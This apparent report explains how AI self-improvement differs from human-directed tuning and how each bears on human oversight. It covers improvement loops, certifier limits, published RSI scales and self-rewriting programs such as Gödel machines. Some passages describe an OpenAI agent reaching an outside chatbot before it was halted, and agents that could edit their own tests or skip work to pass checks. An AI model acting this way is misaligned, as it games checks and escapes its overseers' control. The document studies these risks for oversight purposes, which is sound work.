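# Telling AI Self-Improvement Apart from Human-Directed Tuning, and Why It Matters for Oversight

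## How AI systems are changed, and who changes them

In AI self-improvement, an AI system improves itself, or AI agents build its successor. In human-directed tuning, people decide what to change in an AI system, how to change it and whether to keep the result, even where software carries out the work. Tuning is far more common, and for most of the field's history it was the only kind of change. The two are becoming harder to tell apart because the companies that build the most capable models now hand much of the work to those models. At Anthropic, its model Claude writes most of the code, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies also discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Telling self-improvement from tuning takes some knowledge of what an AI system consists of and of the decisions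 that go into building one.

### Weights, training and scaffolds

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers that it uses to calculate each prediction and that nobody sets by hand. *Understanding AI*, an online introduction, compares the weights to knobs and gives the example of Llama, a family of openly available models with versions of 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Two models can run on identical code and behave quite differently because their weights differ.

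A model's weights are usually set by gradient descent. The training program makes a prediction, measures the error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w, which multiplies the input to give the output. The input is 2, the right answer is 6 and w starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is −16. Gradient descent subtracts a fraction of the slope from the weight. If the fraction is 0.05, w rises to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 3. Training a language model uses the same procedure with billions of weights and a very large amount of text.

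The fraction in that example, the learning rate, is a hyperparameter, a setting that governs training but that gradient descent does not change. Someone has to choose it, and the choice matters. At 0.3 instead of 0.05, w would jump to 5.8 and the squared error would grow to 31.36. Engineers have long used simple programs to try many such settings and report the best.

Predicting text teaches a model to continue what people have written, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. For example, the model produces many solutions to an algebra problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful kind of attempt more likely. *What Decision-Makers Need to Know About AI Training* likens this to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that learned from millions of games against itself, and explains that the method suits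 mathematics and coding because a machine can check the answers, which avoids the expense of having people judge each one. Where no such check exists, someone has to define success in another way, for instance by writing instructions for a second model that grades the first.

A model on its own only returns output. The scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary program around it, consisting of standing instructions (the prompt), tools, memory and control code. Together, the model and scaffold form an agent, a system that can work through a task in many steps. For example, a coding agent receives a bug report, opens the relevant files, edits a line, runs the project's tests and tries again if they fail. At each step, the model produces a command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the result to the model.

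The model and its harness can change separately. When OpenAI announced its flagship model in *GPT-6 Astra*, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI reported that the two together completed web tasks 1.9 times faster than before, a figure that combines the effects of both changes. Devin, another company's coding agent, used the same model in its own harness. Customers also change harnesses. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) explains how to adjust prompts and skills, which doesn't change the model's weights.

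### From a research idea to a released model

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the people who build frontier models, which are among the most capable models of their day, into research scientists and research engineers. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running and collect data, though the two roles overlap. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, breaks the work into more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI decided against sorting them into phases such as pre-training (learning from large bodies of text) and post-training (later refinement, including much reinforcement learning), partly because a task such as writing experiment code occurs in several phases. Any single sequence of steps is a simplification,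 since teams repeat parts of it many times.

Work starts with deciding which ideas deserve staff and computing power, or "compute". Research leads and executives have usually made this decision, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people there still do. It is less clear where the ideas come from. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial …*, from the news site Infobae (2026), summarises a later OpenAI report in which pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring named only human ideas for both models. These accounts are all recollections from people whose own credit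 is at stake, and OpenAI collected them itself.

Engineers have traditionally decided how to turn an idea into training code, and a colleague has reviewed the code before it was merged. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company now supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they are merged, and human review has become a bottleneck.

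Preparing data means choosing what the model will learn from, including which text to keep and which exercises to set. Data teams and researchers make the rules, but companies now apply many of them using language models, which filter training text and grade solutions at very large scale. A participant in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had used his company's internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with their own scoring. That was far more than he could have written himself. A person working at that rate still chooses what sort of exercise to produce, but probably does not read each one closely.

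Researchers then run experiments, mostly small ones, to test changes using little compute. They decide which settings to test, and they or the engineers on duty decide when to stop a run that has gone wrong. Agents already do a good deal of this work, but their success varies by task. According to OpenAI figures reported by Infobae, agents working without help completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs and 35% of assignments to launch them. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so these rates cover only delegated work.

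Choosing among the results is a different skill, which requires judging whether a gain in a small experiment is real, whether it will hold at a larger scale and which changes the big model should include. Senior researchers have usually made the final decision. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Anthropic still counts judgement about which problems matter and which results to trust as a human advantage, "for now".

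Before a company commits to a large training run, its developers use scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size, data and compute to its expected performance, and then fix the design and the dataset. A reference entry, *frontier model*, puts the cost of a run at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, based on figures from around 2024. Senior management has to approve spending on that scale. The formulas predict general performance, but developers don't know which particular abilities a model has until someone examines it after training.

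That examination is called evaluation, and safety and evaluation staff, sometimes with outside testers, decide what to test for and what result would be alarming. Company policies typically schedule such tests during training, before deployment and after it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared them. The policies also set conditions under which the company would halt. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note that AI agents now help with evaluation too. The agents generate test material and summarise the findings, so some of what decision-makers read has already been processed by a model.

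The last decision is whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards. The public evidence that Pistillo and colleagues gathered indicates that senior decision-makers, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still make such consequential go/no-go decisions. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it to the public, so a new model may be used to develop its successor before anyone outside the company has tried it.

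### Four places to make a change

Suppose a coding agent too often deletes files it should keep. Its developers could train the model further on examples of careful behaviour, which changes the weights. They could edit the scaffold so that every deletion needs confirmation. They could change the training process, for example by penalising needless deletions during reinforcement learning, so that later models are more careful. Or they could change the test for success so that a task counts as failed whenever a needed file is missing.

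These changes differ in how easily people can inspect them and how soon they take effect. An edit to the scaffold may be three lines of text that any programmer can read, and it takes effect at once. Further training shifts a huge number of weights by small amounts, and people have to test the model to find out what it will now do differently, because nobody can tell from the weights. A change to the training process may be as short and readable as a scaffold edit, but it does nothing until the next training run, and then it can affect everything the resulting model does.

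The test differs from the other parts of the system because it determines which changes to them are kept. Much AI development is an improvement loop, in which an improver repeatedly proposes changes and an evaluator decides which ones to keep. Anthropic runs a small loop of this kind with each model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude is the improver, and the evaluator is the timer and the checks, which people fixed in advance. If Claude could also edit the checks, the fastest program to pass them might be one that skips the training.

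### What oversight consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI development as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. People can't understand a change without knowing that it happened, so oversight is their ability to see a change, understand it, refuse it before it takes effect and reverse it afterwards.

Seeing what an AI system did requires a record and someone to read it. AI agents produce extensive logs and intermediate outputs, which, as Chan and colleagues point out, can make their work easier to audit than a person's. But a log is of little use if nobody reads it, and agents generate far more material than people do.

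It is harder to establish whether the people responsible for an AI system understand what they are building. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reviews existing proposals for tracking automation and finds that none makes further development conditional on evidence of this understanding. Anthropic published one employee's description of days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is a single person's experience, but it shows how someone can be formally in charge of work without being able to explain it.

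To refuse a change, a person needs the authority to stop it and enough time and information to form a view, but an approval button provides only the authority.

How far people can reverse a change depends on where they made it. Engineers can restore an earlier scaffold from version history in minutes, and companies can return to copies of the weights saved during training. Neither step undoes what an agent did in the meantime. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI incident in which an agent found a route to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run did not end until 2.5 hours after that.

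The need for oversight can also rise while people's ability to provide it stays the same, creating a shortfall that Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap. Automated researchers could widen this gap by producing more code and making more decisions per day. They could also narrow it by freeing people from routine work or supplying better monitoring tools. There is little data on which effect is larger.

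### When agents do most of the steps

People can hand work over to AI agents and still make the decisions themselves. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between executing work, reviewing it and making decisions about it, and find that execution has shifted most towards AI agents and decision-making least. Epoch AI's scale for single tasks makes a similar distinction near its top. At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, there is little or no human involvement.

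A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 is close to that line. People chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rubric, and Claude-powered agents did nearly everything else. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another.

An engineer who sets a learning rate by hand is tuning a program, and so is one who uses a search routine to try a hundred values overnight. It is less clear whether people are still tuning the program when an agent suggests the idea, writes the training code, prepares the data, runs the experiments and recommends which result to scale up, and a person approves the recommendation.

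## The difference between human-directed tuning and self-modification

Whether people are still tuning a program can't depend on who makes the edit, because a machine makes nearly every edit in modern AI. If a machine-made edit were enough for self-improvement, every trained neural network would count as self-improving. No one chooses the individual weight changes in gradient descent, and in reinforcement learning the model even produces the attempts it learns from.

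Automatic hyperparameter search leaves more of the choice to a program. Suppose an engineer lists five learning rates, four model sizes and five ways of mixing the training data. A program trains a small model with each of the 100 combinations and reports the best, which the engineer might never have guessed. The engineer still decided what the program could choose from and what "best" meant. Li (2026) makes the same point about methods that search for whole network designs, noting that they optimise "inside human-specified spaces".

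A change also doesn't count as self-modification just because the machine involved is a language model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026) that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. The distinction has to depend on something else about the change: who proposed it, who decided to keep it, who set the standard of success, whether it lasts, whether it alters the thing that made it, or whether a person could have refused it.

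### Who proposes a change and who keeps it

A grid search takes each setting from a list, while a language model told to speed up some training code writes code that nobody listed. This difference matters more as the range of possible proposals widens. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system that designed learning algorithms by searching more possible designs than human researchers could. Its explanation is that the AI's work was worse than people's but there was far more of it.

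A proposal takes effect only when a person or system accepts it. If a coding agent suggests forty changes to a training script and an engineer rejects thirty-nine, the engineer is directing the work even though every idea came from the agent. It can also be unclear who made a proposal. The OpenAI researcher's main idea worked only after Codex modified it, so the researcher could reasonably claim the idea or share the credit.

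*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts improvement loops by who validates the changes. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal approves changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers fall into the human-on-the-loop group. The count is rough because the survey classified papers mostly by keywords in their titles and abstracts, and it can't include work that companies keep private.

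A program that accepts changes automatically may still be carrying out a person's decision. For example, an engineer can write a rule to keep any change that lowers the error on 10,000 chosen examples by at least 1%, then leave the program running overnight. By morning, the program has used that rule to accept or reject hundreds of changes that the engineer never saw. Whether the engineer would have made the same choices depends on how well the rule captures what they wanted.

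There is a mathematical limit to how good such a rule can be. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) defines a candidate replacement q for a current agent p as an improvement if J(q) > J(p), where J measures quality. A certifier is a program that approves or rejects q. It is sound if it approves only improvements and complete if it approves all of them. The paper proves that, for agents capable of enough self-reference, no certifier that always gives an answer can be both sound and complete. The proof constructs a candidate whose behaviour depends on the certifier's verdict, so that it is an improvement exactly when the certifier rejects it.

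This doesn't prevent reliable checks of narrow changes, such as testing whether a new sorting routine gives the same output on a fixed list in less time. But a certifier for agents in general has to reject some real improvements or approve some false ones, and whoever writes it decides which mistake to risk.

### Who sets the standard of success

Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish two kinds of self-improvement mainly by the standard of success. In what they call bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the mechanisms of improvement. An agent in a bounded loop can have great freedom in what it tries, because people have already defined success.

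Jonathan Zittrain, a law and computer science professor, raises the same issue in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). He asks how anyone would know what counts as "better", and suggests that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition. After a few generations, the systems could be very different from earlier ones. Zittrain adds that this shows how hard it would be to start such a process.

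It isn't always obvious who has set the standard. An agent told to "lower the error on these 10,000 examples" has nothing to interpret, but one told to "build a better successor" has to decide what to measure. A researcher quoted by Der Spiegel (2026) argues that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would work out all the smaller tasks itself. Such a system would have set every standard that anyone could check, even though people had set its goal. The useful question is therefore who wrote the standard that decides which changes are kept.

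A standard can also go out of date. Chen, Wang and Qu use the term "frame lock-in" for a loop that works honestly and stably towards an objective no longer worth pursuing. The loop's own measurements don't reveal the problem, so someone outside it has to notice. If people set a benchmark in January and never review it, they may be directing very little of the loop's work by December, even though they wrote the standard.

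### Whether the change lasts and what it alters

A chatbot that rereads its answer and corrects a mistake has improved the answer, but the next conversation starts with the same model. Chen, Wang and Qu rank changes by how long they last. Revised answers disappear when the task ends, weight updates made during use last for a session, and changes to a scaffold can accumulate indefinitely. Requiring a change to last excludes simple self-correction, but it doesn't separate self-modification from human-directed tuning, because the effects of ordinary training last too.

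A more informative question is whether the change alters the improver. *Rehearse* (2026) studies a loop in which an agent proposes a change to training code, runs the training and keeps the change if the result improves. The agent's weights and source code stay fixed, so the loop can keep producing better models without the agent getting better at building them.

Robotics researchers have drawn this distinction carefully, perhaps because a robot's skills are easy to tell apart from its training. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sorts components by whether the robot uses them to do its job. A library of skills that the robot uses on the job is part of the working system, while code that scores its practice attempts is part of the improvement process. The paper defines a meta-level update as a change that a system makes to the improvement process, such as to the objective or the method of selecting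 updates, and keeps for later rounds.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses symbols to distinguish acting better from teaching better. A learner L acts better after training if J(L′) > J(L), where L′ is the trained learner and J measures performance. To test whether a new training procedure P′ teaches better than the old one, P, researchers apply both to the same starting learner, L₀, with the same resources, and check whether J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)). Suppose a robot can pick up 40 of 100 objects before practice and 60 afterward. The robot now acts better. If a revised practice routine takes a fresh copy of the original robot from 40 to 70 in the same time, the revised routine teaches better than the first.

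According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, defined recursive self-improvement as an increase in a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) note in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that letting a system edit its improver doesn't necessarily make the improver more effective. For example, an agent that rewrote its own instructions every night but was no better at rewriting them after a year would be modifying itself without achieving recursive self-improvement.

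### Whether a person could have refused

Asking whether people can refuse a change helps separate tuning from self-modification only when someone could sensibly review that change, such as a new objective, a dataset or a rewritten training script. People can stop nearly any AI project by cancelling the training run, so that power doesn't distinguish the two. Nobody can refuse one weight update among billions, but few people would call ordinary training self-improvement for that reason.

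Formal authority isn't enough either. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, says in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that people should control AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". Company statements mostly describe authority. For example, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI says that people set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy systems. That account doesn't show how closely anyone examined a particular change before approving it.

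Der Spiegel reports that Anthropic's developers must check AI-written code line by line because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work. But Anthropic says that an automated reviewer reads the code and that human review has become a bottleneck, which makes it doubtful that people still read every line closely.

A person who could have refused a change didn't necessarily direct it, because they might have had a veto and contributed nothing else. But if nobody could have refused it, the only human direction was whatever people fixed beforehand.

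### Five hard cases

A change can be both human-directed and a self-modification. Who directs it depends on who proposes it, who accepts it and who sets the standard of success, while it counts as a self-modification if it persists and affects the system that made it. For example, an engineer might tell a coding agent to edit its own scaffold so that it asks for confirmation before deleting anything. The engineer then reads the new lines and saves them. The agent has edited itself, but the engineer requested the change and decided to keep it.

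Grid search is easy to classify as human-directed tuning. People write the list of settings to try, the scoring rule and the instructions for choosing a winner, and running the search does not change the search program.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is harder to classify. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes new versions of a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the search builds on the better ones. Chen, Wang and Qu list its results for Google's AI infrastructure, including better data-centre scheduling, simpler chip circuits and faster matrix-multiplication kernels (the small programs that do much of the arithmetic in training). They call AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development.

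AlphaEvolve is best described as human-directed work that feeds back into the model doing the improving. It has sped up code used to train Google's own models, but a faster kernel only trains the same model in less time. The model doesn't get better at writing kernels unless Google uses the saved time to train a better one. People also decided that the code should run faster and still give the right output, which is an unusually clear standard.

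When a model writes training data for its successor, it changes the successor rather than itself. *Continually self-improving AI* shows why developers would want this. In that work, a model turned a small collection of documents into training data that taught more than the documents could teach directly. People usually choose the subject and the filtering rules, but few could read all the data that passes the filters.

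The filters are imperfect too. A program that keeps every solution with the right final answer also keeps lucky guesses with faulty reasoning. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that training loops of this kind transmit bias as efficiently as capability. A model can therefore pass on habits that nobody chose, even when people approved the plan. The process is closer to self-improvement if the model also decides what its successor needs to learn.

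An agent that edits its own scaffold and keeps the edit is modifying itself, even though its weights stay the same. Whether people direct the modification depends on the agent's permissions. An engineer may have to review the edit before it takes effect, or the agent may be able to save the new instructions and start its next task with them without review.

A researcher who approves AI-written training changes without reading them still appears in the records as the person who made the decision. Tuning can be human-directed even when the researcher hasn't read the changes. Programmers can responsibly run machine code they have never read because they wrote the source code and can test the result. The researcher is in a similar position if a test they understand would have caught a bad change.

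Suppose, however, that the agent reduces a penalty for needless deletions because this raises a benchmark score. The researcher sees the higher score and approves the change without realizing that it involves a tradeoff, so nobody has considered whether the gain is worth the lost files.

| Case | Who proposes the change? | Who decides to keep it? | Who sets the standard? | Does it last? | Does the improver change? | Could a person refuse it? | Result |
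|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | A program, from a list people wrote | A program, by a rule people wrote | People | Yes, in the trained model | No | Yes | Human-directed tuning |
| AlphaEvolve speeding up training code | A language model | An automatic evaluator during the search; people can decide on use | People | Yes, in the training code | Indirectly, through later models | Yes, before using the code | Human-directed, with feedback to the improver |
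| A model producing training data for its successor | The model, usually on subjects people chose | Usually filters that people set up | Usually people | Yes, in the successor's weights | Only if the successor produces the next round | The dataset, yes; each example, rarely | Usually tuning; closer to self-improvement if the model chooses what to teach |
| An agent editing its own scaffold | The agent | The agent, a test or a person | Usually people | Yes, if saved | Yes, but not its weights | Depends on permissions | Self-modification, human-directed or not |
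| Unread approval of AI-written training changes | An AI agent | A person in name; in practice the agent or its tests | People set the goal, but perhaps not the test | Yes, in the model it trains | Only if that model does later work | In name; in practice only with a good test | Human-directed only if a test they understand stands in for reading |

In the last case, a person makes each decision, whereas in an AlphaEvolve search an automatic evaluator makes thousands of them. The search can still be more human-directed than the last case, because its evaluator applies a standard that people understood when they wrote it.

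### Which "self" improves

The definitions differ on whether a single system has to change. In Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an early AI designs "an improved version of itself". Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an AI system creating "another, better AI system". Zittrain compares the new system to a child, which then has a child of its own. Because a child and its parent are different individuals, on that view no system has strictly improved itself.

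Whether an AI has modified itself depends on what counts as the "self", so people who agree on what happened can still disagree about the answer. Suppose one version of Claude writes the code that trains the next. If the self is a set of weights, there has been no self-modification, because the first version's weights haven't changed. If it is the line of models called Claude, the line has improved itself, with whatever help people gave. If it is the whole company, including its staff and computers, Anthropic has improved its own product, as companies normally do.

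In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Eryk Salvaggio asks what precisely the "self" is and argues that where people draw a system's boundary affects their understanding of what it can do. The agents in a group are often copies of one trained model, so they may add little variety. Salvaggio compares a fully enclosed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which produces a howl instead of a better sound. In his view, something outside the loop has to supply a new signal or change the existing one.

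He bases part of this argument on a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, who describe every self-improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". They say the quality of the substitute limits what the loop can achieve. They rank the signals from most to least reliable: formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs; tests that run code; AI models trained or instructed to judge quality; and a model's own confidence. They report that the strongest self-improvement has come from loops with the more reliable signals, but call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

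In the Mirror Loop study, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without an outside signal. The amount of change in the content fell by 55% over the rounds, as the models increasingly restated what they already had. Adding a single verification step in the third round was enough to restore progress.

The experiment supports Salvaggio's comparison for closed loops, which receive no outside information. Chen, Wang and Qu agree that such loops degrade, but add that no practical system needs to work that way. Developers can bring in outside information through proof checkers, code tests and fresh data. It remains unknown how much is enough to prevent degradation.

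This also affects what counts as the "self". Suppose a model writes solutions and a second copy of it grades them. The two run as separate programs, but they share weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. For the purpose of catching errors, they are therefore one system, even if they have different names or version numbers. Chen, Wang and Qu cite research in which training with this kind of arrangement rewarded the mistakes a model was most confident about.

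A timer replaces human judgement about whether a faster program is what people need. It doesn't replace judgement about speed, because it measures speed better than any person could. Chen, Wang and Qu similarly distinguish assessing a research direction from thinking of one. Researchers can at least test the assessment. In SoundnessBench, a test using 1,099 research proposals, all twelve leading models tended to be too optimistic about whether proposals were sound. Chen, Wang and Qu see no comparable signal for noticing that a question is no longer worth asking.

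*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a way to discuss self-improvement without settling what the "self" is. It treats recursive improvement as a process that can involve agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers. The process is recursive because gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. According to the paper, anyone who calls such a process autonomous should specify how much people are involved and at which points. This information is more useful than knowing whether two versions of Claude are the same individual.

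### How the published scales draw the line

In September 2026, thirty-five Chinese researchers from Tsinghua University, the technology company ByteDance and other institutions published the most detailed scale in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The preprint had not been peer-reviewed when Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* covered it in October. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the five levels. At Level 1, an AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Level 3, it decides what to learn next, and at Level 4, it decides how to adapt after deployment. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself.

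Changes must also last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. The scale therefore covers persistence, the effect on the improver and how many decisions the AI makes. It gives less weight to refusal. Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the tests, control access to resources and veto releases, so a Level 5 system could be under much firmer human control than a Level 2 system.

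The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels, placing 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. This looks inconsistent with findings from the research organisation RAND. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) introduces a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement and reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

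Both findings can be true, because a paper can reach Level 5 by letting a system revise how it improves in one narrow setting, while RAND's finding is about running a research programme. The Chinese researchers themselves consider sustained gains across successive generations of models an unsolved problem.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has a definition that requires more than Level 1 does. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) to mean that an AI system can improve its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. A system that only carried out an upgrade people had designed wouldn't meet this definition. The institute expects RSI to develop gradually and says there is no agreement on which signals should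 lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs the institute's AI security research, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The question about configurations makes sense because the same model can tune someone else's program in one configuration and edit its own scaffold in another.

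The companies also define RSI differently. The Harvard Gazette quotes Anthropic describing it as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". OpenAI uses the term more broadly, according to Help Net Security, to mean AI helping to develop more capable AI that can contribute to further advances. AlphaEvolve's kernels might count as an early example in OpenAI's sense, but they would fall far short of Anthropic's definition. On the Chinese scale they would be around Levels 1 and 2, because people chose the problem and the model worked out a solution.

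*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robotics research, uses a scale that requires more evidence than the Chinese one. Its levels run from adaptation within one task, through lasting gains, to inherited changes in the improvement process. A system reaches the top level only if researchers have verified that its revised improver is better. The Chinese scale puts a system at Level 5 if it can redesign the process, so a system with complete freedom to rewrite its training could reach that level without evidence that its changes helped.

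Some researchers have started to report their results more precisely. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which studies agents that control robots, notes that many people now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that edit prompts, tools or memory while the model stays frozen. The paper uses the term in that sense, places its own system at the first three Chinese levels and makes no claim to the fifth. It calls a gain self-improvement only where the gain can be compared with a control run.

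### A difference of kind or of degree

Toner and colleagues found that observers interpret the same use of AI in research differently. Some see an early self-improvement loop, and others see ordinary tools in work that people direct. Ball argues that these are different kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps make more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron and railways carried materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology "can autonomously plan and execute the development of its successor". He finds ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion.

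Ball works for a company that uses AI to build AI, and he opposes a ban on the practice. Still, his distinction identifies a difference that the iron comparison makes easy to see, since iron has never decided what to make next. The distinction is harder to apply to intermediate cases. If an AI plans and carries out nine-tenths of the work on its successor, and a person chooses between two finished designs, it is unclear which kind of recursion occurred. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and calls the pursuit of RSI "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", sees a continuum. He told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's figures show AI doing more and more of the research and getting closer to full autonomy.

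Both views seem partly right under these criteria. The share of proposals that come from AI can rise a little every month, and so can the share of changes that people approve without understanding them. By these measures, tuning gradually becomes self-improvement, and any cut-off would be a convention. Anthropic's scale for how far AI leads a task measures this kind of change.

An agent either has or lacks permission to edit its own scaffold, to apply its edits before anyone reviews them, and to alter the test that decides which edits survive, so these permissions can change all at once. Chen, Wang and Qu consider the last the most consequential, because a closed loop that rewrites its own definition of "better" no longer has a fixed standard outside it. A weak agent might achieve nothing with that permission, while a strong agent could speed up research enormously without it and still be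 working to a standard set by humans. A company could therefore move from human-directed tuning to self-modification without a new model, if an engineer gave an existing agent write access to the file that contains its tests.

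## Programs that rewrite their own code

An agent that can edit its own tests can make any change pass. To guard against this, Schmidhuber's (2003) *Gödel Machines* describes a program that must prove a rewrite is useful before making it. With that proof, the program may rewrite any of its own code, including the code that decides on rewrites. The Gödel machine remains theoretical, but researchers have since built programs that rewrite themselves using tests instead of proofs.

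### Rewriting only after a proof

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that people have written. One interacts with the world and collects rewards, while the other searches for proofs. People also supply axioms, the formal statements from which the machine reasons. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting code, what people know about the environment, and the goal. A typical goal is to maximise utility, the total reward that the machine can expect from the present time t until the end of its life at time T:

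u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites and tries to prove, for one of them, that

u(run this rewrite now) > u(leave the code as it is).

The machine runs a rewrite when it can show that doing so would bring more reward than keeping its current code. It doesn't need to calculate either reward. Suppose a routine will take up 400,000 of the machine's remaining steps, and a rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install would double the routine's speed. The rewrite saves 199,000 steps overall. If spare steps can only help, the rewrite is worth making whatever the exact rewards are.

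A machine that doesn't change its code keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, but it is optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function, and only if the axioms are consistent.

The machine may even replace its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one, so it can't make its task easier just by adopting a less demanding one. But it will pursue a badly chosen utility function however extreme the results. If repeating one simple action forever brings the greatest reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

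### Why proofs are out of practical reach

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power. Like every certifier that never approves a false improvement, it misses some real ones. Schmidhuber replies that this shouldn't worry anyone, because people couldn't prove the value of those rewrites either. But people often adopt changes without proof, and many of them work.

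The axioms are a bigger obstacle in practice. To prove that a change will help a coding agent, someone would have to describe formally how its language model will respond to the change and what software problems the agent will meet. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests. The tool seems certain to help, but if it was designed for one setup, it may confuse an agent that works in a different one. The paper concludes that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system.

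Schmidhuber's design allows for uncertainty, since its axioms can include probabilities and its proofs can be about expected rewards. But someone has to supply those probabilities, and nobody can derive them from a model's billions of weights.

### Replacing proof with testing

Self-modifying programs that relied on trial and error are older than the Gödel machine. In the early 1980s, EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as code that it could modify and test. But Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that EURISKO depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues automated this kind of check with the success-story algorithm. The algorithm periodically checked whether rewards had come faster since each self-modification, and undid the modifications after which they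 had not.

These early programs had to search through enormous numbers of possible low-level edits. A language model narrows the search because it can suggest edits that would make sense to a programmer.

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2024, starts with a seed improver, a program that uses a language model to improve other programs. STOP scores an improver by the quality of the solutions it produces, a measure called meta-utility, and uses that score to update the improver itself.

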